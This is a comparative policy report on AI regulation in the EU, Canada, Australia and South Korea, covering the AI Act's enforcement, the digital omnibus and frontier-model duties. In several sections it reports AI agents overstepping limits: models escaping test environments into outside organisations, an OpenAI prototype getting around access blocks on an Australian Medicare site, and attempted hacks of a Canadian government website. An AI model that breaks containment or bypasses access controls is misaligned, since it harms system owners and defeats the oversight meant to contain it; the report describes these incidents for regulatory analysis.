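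According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025), the Commission's working definition of a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language. The act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The count includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so it includes a little of the computation that distillation would otherwise hide.

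A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model passes the threshold or will do so. It can then argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on evidence such as its benchmark scores or the number of businesses using it. DeepSeek's V3 is below the threshold, so DeepSeek has only the basic duties for it unless the Commission designates it. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

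The power to designate models below the compute threshold answers, in principle, the main objection to such thresholds, which is that they become outdated. To use it, regulators in Brussels have to find efficient models that no company was obliged to report and show that they are dangerous enough to designate. They also have to supervise the models above the threshold, which are far more numerous than when legislators chose it. GPT-4 was then one of very few, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

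### What a developer must do

The act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners, sets out specific steps for meeting those duties. It was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, leaving developers just over three weeks to prepare.

| Duty in the act | Models covered | What the Code adds |
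|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents and inform businesses that build on the model | All general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-weight ones | A standard form |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | All general-purpose models | No getting around paywalls; a contact for complaints |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Systemic risk only | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
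| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | A written safety framework, and a report on each model to the AI Office |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | A first report within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, or 5 days for a serious cyber breach |
| Secure the model against theft | Systemic risk only | Protection against insiders and criminal hackers |

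The Code requires every developer of a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides how much of each risk is acceptable but must explain its reasoning. The drafters could hardly have set numerical limits, because there is little agreement on what a safe result looks like. But without them, an official who thinks a company's limit is too high has to argue the point case by case.

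Signing the Code is voluntary, since developers can comply with the act in other ways. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused the whole Code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, which matters because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

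The act still binds companies that offer models in the EU but have not signed the code of practice. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Nobody could enforce these duties for their first year. The lack of enforcement power was most obvious with Anthropic's Mythos. On 11 May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it would like the same from Anthropic, which had not yet agreed, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Later that month Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos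 AI Model* (2026) reported. Anthropic then offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Despite having a statute, the Commission was asking companies for voluntary access that spring, as AISI did.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the rules in stages, which Christoph sets out. It can first demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The developer can offer commitments during this process, and the Commission can make them binding instead of continuing the case.

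The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

The Commission does not seem eager to start with the strongest of these powers. Its official guide to the change, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and says that they will continue as before. These talks could work well for the same reason that AISI gets useful help from engineers, which is that the engineers are not under investigation. But a company that stops cooperating with the AI Office can now receive an order.

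Staffing is the weaker part of the arrangement. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, gave a slightly higher figure for the safety unit and said that most of its members have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff.

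The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the expansion as already happening, but Soares found that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with these posts, the office would have far fewer than the 160 people that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain wants supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, concluded that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

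### The first requests, and agents that escaped during a test

The AI Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The compliance and safety teams would have about two people for each company if they did no other work. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about evaluation, incidents and security.

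The Hugging Face incident and a similar one at Anthropic, whose models had got into three outside organisations during tests, had already presented a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the requests to the most advanced developers covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

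On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to keep the law out of laboratories, and in 2023 few of them probably foresaw that a model being tested in one could break into another company's systems. However, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A developer must manage the dangers of a systemic-risk model throughout the model's life, so poor containment in testing might breach that duty if the model is also on sale in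 the EU. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the internet.

The companies' reading of the exemption is more natural, but the Commission's better fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules. A duty to prevent loss of control is much less useful if it begins only when a product goes on sale. A court may have to choose between the two readings. The Commission would have an even harder case to make if the developer did not offer the model in Europe, as was true of Mythos 5.1 at first.

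The incident-reporting duty had been in force for almost a year when OpenAI's agents escaped. Yet *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". If he was right, the research exemption had already deprived the AI Office of an early warning.

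An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing use and test results. The AI Office has the legal right to do this, but it needs people who can tell when a well-written safety report leaves something out.

### National authorities

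The AI Office supervises models, but national authorities are to enforce most of the rules on products and services that use AI, from recruitment tools to exam software. Each of the 27 member states had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 and make one of them the single contact point for the public and EU institutions. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

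The count may slightly overstate the delay, because a government can choose a regulator well before formally appointing it. Germany had chosen its telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, but an early election in February 2025 had delayed the law that would appoint it. Spain had set up a new AI agency before the act was final, so the deadline was achievable for a government that started early.

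Some authorities are now at work, and at a meeting in Brussels in November 2026, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and of the act's bans. But when enforcement began that summer, the European Commission was still reminding governments, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), to designate their authorities properly and give them adequate resources. An authority without staff or funding cannot inspect a recruitment tool, so people in countries that are slow to set one up have less protection than their neighbours under the same law.

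This shortage does not weaken the rules for frontier models, because the EU deliberately chose to have the AI Office enforce those directly. EU data protection law relies on national regulators, and complaints against the largest technology companies have often waited years with the regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters.

### Why the standards ran late

The act requires the maker of a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not define that level. Under EU product law, technical standards supply that kind of detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have complied. Without such a standard, each company has to work out the requirements for itself, and a regulator may disagree with its interpretation.

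In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write European standards, to cover ten subjects by April 2025. They missed that date, and in late 2025 they hoped to finish the main standards around the end of 2026. One reason for the delay is that volunteer experts, many of them employed by the companies concerned, draft the standards by consensus, and national standards bodies then comment and vote. Another is that the Commission made its request seven months before negotiators agreed on the act, so the experts started work on a law that was still changing.

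The subject also made the standards hard to write. Existing international standards for AI mostly help an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An engineer can specify the load that a lift cable must bear, but there is no comparable figure for how much worse a recruitment tool may perform for one ethnic group than for another, and a committee of engineers has no obvious authority to choose one. The same technical uncertainty affects the testing of frontier models.

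In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work by using small drafting groups and dropping the final vote for some standards. This saved months but somewhat disadvantaged the smaller organisations that already found it hard to follow the process.

### The digital omnibus

Virkkunen said in September 2025 that she opposed delaying the act, but stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Neither condition was close to being met. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

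Under the proposal, the start date of the high-risk rules depended on the standards. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The rules for AI inside regulated products would have applied twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

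Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the regulation appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
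|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
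| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The fixed dates are the same as the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. Companies now know when the rules will apply, but they also get the longest proposed delay, even if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them.

Besides changing the timetable, the omnibus exempted machinery from direct application of the act. Machinery will instead get its AI requirements through its own safety law. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had decided were not high-risk, but legislators restored that duty, as Osborne Clarke reported in May. The omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of AI products built on their maker's own model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This puts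 chatbots such as ChatGPT under one regulator, but it gives more work to an office that was already short of staff.

### Repair or retreat

The delay can be defended as a repair. Without it, companies with high-risk products would have faced heavy requirements in August 2026 before the standards were finished, and in many countries they would have had no working regulator to ask for advice. Large firms would have paid lawyers to guess what the law required, while small ones might have withdrawn useful products or ignored a law that nobody was ready to enforce. The new ban and the restored registration duty also suggest that the EU was not simply giving up.

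Critics can point out that in July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and that the Commission refused but proposed one four months later. In February 2025 it had already announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The missing authorities are also a weak excuse for governments to give, because most of them missed a deadline they had agreed to and then voted to postpone the rules those authorities were meant to enforce.

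American pressure was real, but it does not explain the omnibus well. The US government had objected to the Code of Practice in April 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, yet the omnibus left those rules on schedule. It delayed the high-risk rules, which helps German manufacturers and French banks at least as much as it helps OpenAI. The leading American developers had also stayed in Europe and signed the Code, although GovAI's figures suggest that some releases reach Europe late or not at all. In July 2026 the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a competition law, and Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The AI Office still sent its first letters a month later.

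The delay therefore looks mostly like a repair, though its length and the exemption for machinery reflect industry pressure more. American pressure will matter more if the Commission has to decide whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, because letters cost a company little, while a fine of 3% of turnover could start a trade dispute. A second postponement of the high-risk rules in 2027 would be much harder to defend as a repair, since the EU will have had the extra time it said it needed.

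## Canada and Australia: proposed laws that were dropped

Canada's government introduced an AI bill in Parliament five months before ChatGPT appeared, and Australia's government proposed mandatory rules in September 2024. Neither proposal became law, so both countries still relied on older laws and companies' goodwill in September 2026, when reports emerged that AI agents had targeted their government websites.

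### Canada's bill and its missing definition

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022. It was one part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. AIDA was meant to prevent two kinds of damage from "high-impact" AI systems: harm to individuals, including psychological harm and financial loss, and biased results. A company responsible for such a system would have had to:

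- assess the risks, reduce them and check that its measures worked
- keep records of what it had done
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could have ordered an audit or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue, according to *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2023).

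The bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later, in secondary legislation. BLG's *The AIDA companion document* (2023) counts this among many core concepts that the draft left open. A company that sold software for scheduling hospital nurses could not have told from the bill whether it had any duties. The law firm Dentons wrote that the bill "lacks substance", and another firm, McMillan, noted that critics had made the same complaint in parliamentary debates. Startup founders told Hemmadi that the missing detail worried them, since they could see the size of the fines but not what would trigger them.

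Leaving details to ministers makes a law easier to update, but here MPs had to vote without knowing which companies the law would bind. They also could not easily judge whether it was too harsh or too weak.

Champagne's ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), tried to fill some of the gaps in March 2023 with a companion document. It gave examples of systems that might count as high-impact, such as those that screen job applicants, identify people by their faces or influence behaviour on a large scale. It also set out a two-year timetable for the regulations, starting after the bill passed: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of further consultation and three to bring the rules into force. DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) reported that the law would take effect no sooner than 2025.

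ISED also planned to be the regulator. The ministry promotes Canadian industry and had spent years funding AI research and start-ups. The minister would have enforced AIDA with help from an AI and Data Commissioner, who would have been a ministry official. This was practical, because the ministry had more AI expertise than most of the government and could have started work sooner than a new agency. But the same minister would have been responsible for both attracting AI companies to Canada and deciding whether to halt their products.

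### General-purpose models added by amendment

ChatGPT appeared while the bill was at an early stage in the House of Commons. AIDA's drafters, like those of Europe's AI Act, had thought mainly of systems with a particular use. Champagne told the Commons industry committee in September 2023 that he would amend the bill. He sent the committee the full text of the amendments in late November, 17 months after he had introduced the original bill.

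The amendments listed seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts. They also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems. A developer would have had to assess and reduce the risks before releasing such a system, and help the public recognise its output. In the meantime, ISED published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, which Canadian companies such as Cohere signed.

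This was a substantial improvement, but it came after the committee had begun its hearings. For two months, witnesses commented on a text that the minister had already promised to replace.

Civil society groups complained that the government had not consulted the public before it introduced AIDA. They wanted a regulator independent of ISED and pointed out that the bill did not apply to federal departments. Other critics objected that it covered harm to individuals but not to communities. Large technology companies thought the new list too broad, particularly where it covered the systems that rank and moderate content on their platforms. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later led the international safety report, however, urged MPs to pass a law quickly even if it was imperfect.

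The committee started voting on the bill clause by clause in spring 2024. It got stuck on the privacy sections, which came first, and never reached AIDA. That autumn a dispute over government documents about a green technology fund halted most business in the Commons. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the parliamentary session, so C-27 died. Even if MPs had passed the bill that month, companies would not have had to comply until early 2027 under ISED's two-year timetable.

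### What Canada has done since

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election the following month. He appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would not bring AIDA back in its old form and wanted to focus less on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute outlasted Trudeau's government, which launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of ISED and does its own research as well as funding outside work. Its budget averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what AISI receives in Britain, and like AISI it cannot order a developer to do anything. The 2024 budget also set aside C$5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner's office, which could not enforce anything unless AIDA passed.

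Solomon's government again proposed binding rules in June 2026, this time for chatbots. Bill C-34 would impose a "duty to act responsibly" on the companies behind them, Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend heavily on how the details were worked out, much as critics had said of AIDA. In September Solomon promised that the planned Digital Safety Commission would be a regulator "with teeth", according to Nichols (2026) in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*.

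Under AIDA, a ministry would have regulated the industry it promotes. A separate commission would avoid that problem. But a law that protects chatbot users would probably do little about an agent that attacks a website during a developer's own tests.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia's proposal was more detailed than AIDA, although it never got as far as a bill. Ed Husic, the industry minister, published a proposals paper in September 2024 with ten "guardrails" for high-risk AI. An organisation would have had to:

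1. set up and publish a process for deciding who is accountable
2. manage the risks
3. protect the system and check the quality of its data
4. test the system and monitor it in use
5. make sure that people can intervene
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or its decisions
7. let people affected by the system challenge it
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
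10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that it has met the other nine.

On the same day Husic published a voluntary standard with nearly identical contents, so that companies could begin before any law passed.

In the paper, the government proposed two routes by which AI would count as high-risk. The first depended on how people were expected to use a system. The government suggested judging this by principles rather than a fixed list of uses. These included the likely effect on people's rights, their health and safety, their legal position, particular groups and society as a whole, and how severe and widespread that effect would be. Principles can cover a use that nobody has thought of yet, but they leave each company to work out whether it is covered. Two lawyers could easily disagree about whether software that schedules nurses is high-risk, for example. The government therefore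 also asked whether a list, like Europe's, would be better.

The second route covered general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody can foresee all their uses. The paper defined these as models that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. That definition would include a small open-weight model adapted by a university as well as OpenAI's most powerful model. The government recognised the difficulty and asked whether all ten guardrails should apply to every such model, or only some of them.

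The paper also left open how to put the guardrails into law. Ministers could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework act that other laws would refer to, or create a single AI act with its own regulator. The paper set out the advantages of each option. Leaving the choice open was reasonable for a consultation, but it meant that Husic's successor inherited a list of duties with no settled way to enforce them.

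### Why the government set the guardrails aside

After Labor won re-election in May 2025, Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. Husic kept arguing for a single AI act from the back benches.

The strongest official case against the guardrails came from the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy. In an interim report in August 2025, it estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the Australian economy over ten years. It recommended that ministers pause the guardrails until they had reviewed existing laws for gaps. It said the government should first try to amend any law that failed to deal with a harm from AI, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Business groups made similar arguments and warned that rules unique to Australia would discourage investment.

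The commission's approach makes sense for many ordinary uses of AI. If an employer rejects a job applicant because of her sex, discrimination law should apply whether a manager or software made the decision, and a second set of rules might only confuse people. The approach works less well for frontier models because existing laws mostly bind the companies that use a model, as British ministers acknowledged in February 2024.

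The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and dropped its proposed guardrails. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that Australia would have no standalone AI act and would continue to rely on laws covering privacy, consumer protection, copyright, work and online safety, and on sector-specific rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on safety, allowed for "targeted laws where needed". Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision "a major reversal".

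Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted, while partly meeting unions' demand that workers be central to the plan. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that critics doubted existing law was enough for automated decisions with serious consequences.

Ministers offered an Australian AI Safety Institute instead of the guardrails, having announced it the week before. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reports that it would receive A$29.9 million, about £15 million, and start in early 2026. Both safety campaigners and industry wanted an institute. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* notes that the Business Council of Australia had called for one. Companies can support an institute that studies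 models more easily than a law, because the institute cannot compel them to do anything.

### Agents in government systems

The National AI Plan relied on existing law, and a difficult case arose less than seven months after its release. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes how the model got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with data from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. It obtained no personal details or individual records, only totals that the government has since published.

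According to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, about the breach on 10 September. That was twelve weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the company wrote to a generic email address that staff check once a day. The model was a prototype still in training, and nobody had asked it to break in.

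The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a review. His department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published on 10 November, judged both the speed and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", though it said the company was constructive afterwards. It also criticised the government, whose officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but not for a break-in by a research tool with no attacker behind it. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so for some time nobody considered what it meant for policy.

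The Canadian case is less certain. On 30 September, the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). The target was Library and Archives Canada, the national library. Nichols (2026), in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, reports that Canada's cyber security agency found no sign of a breach. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, but The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt* quotes it as saying the tactics matched earlier activity it had traced to the company. The Canadian public heard about the attempt from outside researchers, and no developer has been shown to be responsible.

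A more damaging attack on Canada came in November, but people carried it out. Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* (2026) describes hackers using AI tools over several weeks. The systems they broke into included the website where companies apply for export permits. The foreign ministry detected that breach on 25 November and restored the system three days later. AP's *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026) reports that the hackers stole government data, though officials have not said what it was.

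These incidents call for different rules. Requiring developers to contain and monitor their models might have prevented the Australian breach, and requiring them to report incidents would have revealed it sooner. Neither requirement would do much about hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Two responses

Carney has responded mainly with diplomacy. Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Canada joined an international AI safety declaration that autumn, and after the November attack Carney again called for countries to cooperate. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a critic who said that anyone wondering how well voluntary standards work should "go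 talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had a mass shooting in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police.

Australia has gone further. It began to change direction in July 2026, two months before the government knew about the Medicare breach. In a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese announced that a new Office of AI in his department would draft legal standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027 and warned against leaving national security to "the control of foreign monopolies". The standards were mainly about large data centres, including their use of energy and water, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Ministers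 also published a list of consumer safety priorities that month, including privacy and AI at work.

The breach shifted the debate from data centres to the models themselves. A joint parliamentary committee set up in August sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

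On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers that operate in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. The proposal covers far fewer companies than the guardrails would have, but requires more of them.

| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Proposed duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models |
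| Testing | By the company, with a conformity assessment | Company must allow independent evaluation |
| Security | Protect the system and its data | Controls throughout development and deployment |
| Incident reports | No separate guardrail | Required quickly |
| Rights for people affected | To be told about AI, and to challenge its decisions | None among the six |
| Enforcement | Undecided | A dedicated regulator with "significant penalties" |

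The other duties are to manage serious risks, publish a safety framework and keep up with the standards as they change. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They included considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes adds that ministers will look at an offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Neither step commits the government to creating a penalty.

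The European Union already has most of these duties in force, although Albanese called Australia "a first mover". The 2024 guardrails might not have helped much with the Medicare breach even if Parliament had passed them immediately. None of the ten required incident reporting, and they might not have covered a prototype in an American company's training run at all. As written, the new proposal addresses both problems because it covers development and requires prompt notice of incidents.

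Enforcing it against a company based in California will be harder. Australia's best source of leverage is that developers want to build there, because it has land and renewable energy. OpenAI, for example, is involved in a very large data centre outside Sydney. The review recommended encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in the country, partly to increase this leverage. Such projects could also weaken it, because a government that relies on a company's data centre for jobs and investment may hesitate to fine the company.

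The parliamentary committee's final report, in late November, made more than 40 recommendations and noted the planned regulator. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that none of the recommendations is law yet. The government has not published a bill for the six duties or set a date for one.

### Why the first attempts failed

In Canada, Champagne lost well over a year to poor drafting, because he had to tell MPs what his own bill covered and then add the models that worried people most. But drafting was only part of the problem. Even a complete and well-written AIDA would have had to wait behind the privacy sections of C-27, which the committee could not finish. A separate AI bill might have reached a vote before Trudeau resigned. British ministers made a similar mistake when they tied frontier AI to copyright.

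The bill ran out of time when Parliament was prorogued, but Carney's government could have introduced the amended text as a new bill in the summer of 2025, with three years of criticism to draw on. Solomon decided against it because the new government had different priorities.

In Australia, policy was the main cause from the start. No bill ran out of time, and the same party was in power before and after the decision. Technical uncertainty was real, as the 2024 paper's difficulty with general-purpose models shows, but the Productivity Commission based its case on the cost of new rules and the adequacy of existing ones. Dependence on foreign developers cannot explain the timing, because Australia depended on American companies just as much when it promised binding duties in November 2026 as when it ruled them out eleven months earlier.

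Albanese has time to pass a law, since the next federal election is not due until 2028. His government will first have to decide which developers the law applies to. So far it has described them as those with "the most technologically advanced models", which is no more precise than "high-impact" was in Canada's bill. If ministers leave the definition to later regulations, Australian MPs will find it as hard as Canadian MPs did to judge what they are voting for.

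## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk-yeol for declaring martial law. Canada's AI bill failed during a political crisis that same winter. The South Korean act took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts safety duties on the developers of very large models. The government has not publicly named a model that these duties cover and has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

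### Nineteen bills become one

A parliamentary subcommittee merged seven AI bills in February 2023, on the principle that companies could release products first and the state would regulate later. The National Human Rights Commission objected to that principle, and the bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly soon filed more AI bills. By November, the Assembly's science committee had 19, which it combined into one. Of the 264 Assembly members present for the vote, 260 supported the combined bill.

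Merging the bills probably made the law easier to pass. Both main parties wanted money and data centres for Korean AI companies, so members who cared mostly about safety and those who cared mostly about growth could support the same text. In Britain, tying AI safety to copyright made legislation harder to pass.

*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found little detail in the final text about how far the duties extend or which companies in a supply chain each one binds. The Ministry of Science and ICT filled in much of this by decree and in guidelines. Like the Canadian ministry that would have enforced AIDA, it both promotes and regulates the industry.

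### Support for industry, and duties for high-impact AI

Much of the act is industrial policy. The official English contents list of the amended act (KLRI, 2026) shows 17 articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, including help for start-ups, training data and data centres, and six on companies' duties. The Assembly amended the act before it took effect, mainly to add more support. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the changes that took effect in July 2026 encourage public bodies to adopt AI.

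"High-impact" AI is the Korean counterpart of Europe's high-risk category. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add more by decree. A system counts as high-impact only if it is used in one of these areas and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

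A company that provides such a system must manage its risks, protect users, keep records and have people supervise it. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the company must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, which is weaker than a duty to do so. A company unsure whether its system counts can ask the ministry for a formal answer, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

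The act also requires companies to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to label what generative AI produces.

### The duties for very large models

The act left the government to set a compute threshold by decree, and it chose 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. Crossing the threshold is not enough to bring a system under the safety duties. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, it must meet three conditions:

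1. its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total
2. it uses the most advanced AI technology
3. it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company responsible must then find, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results of all this work to the science minister. A system used for hiring or medical care could also be high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

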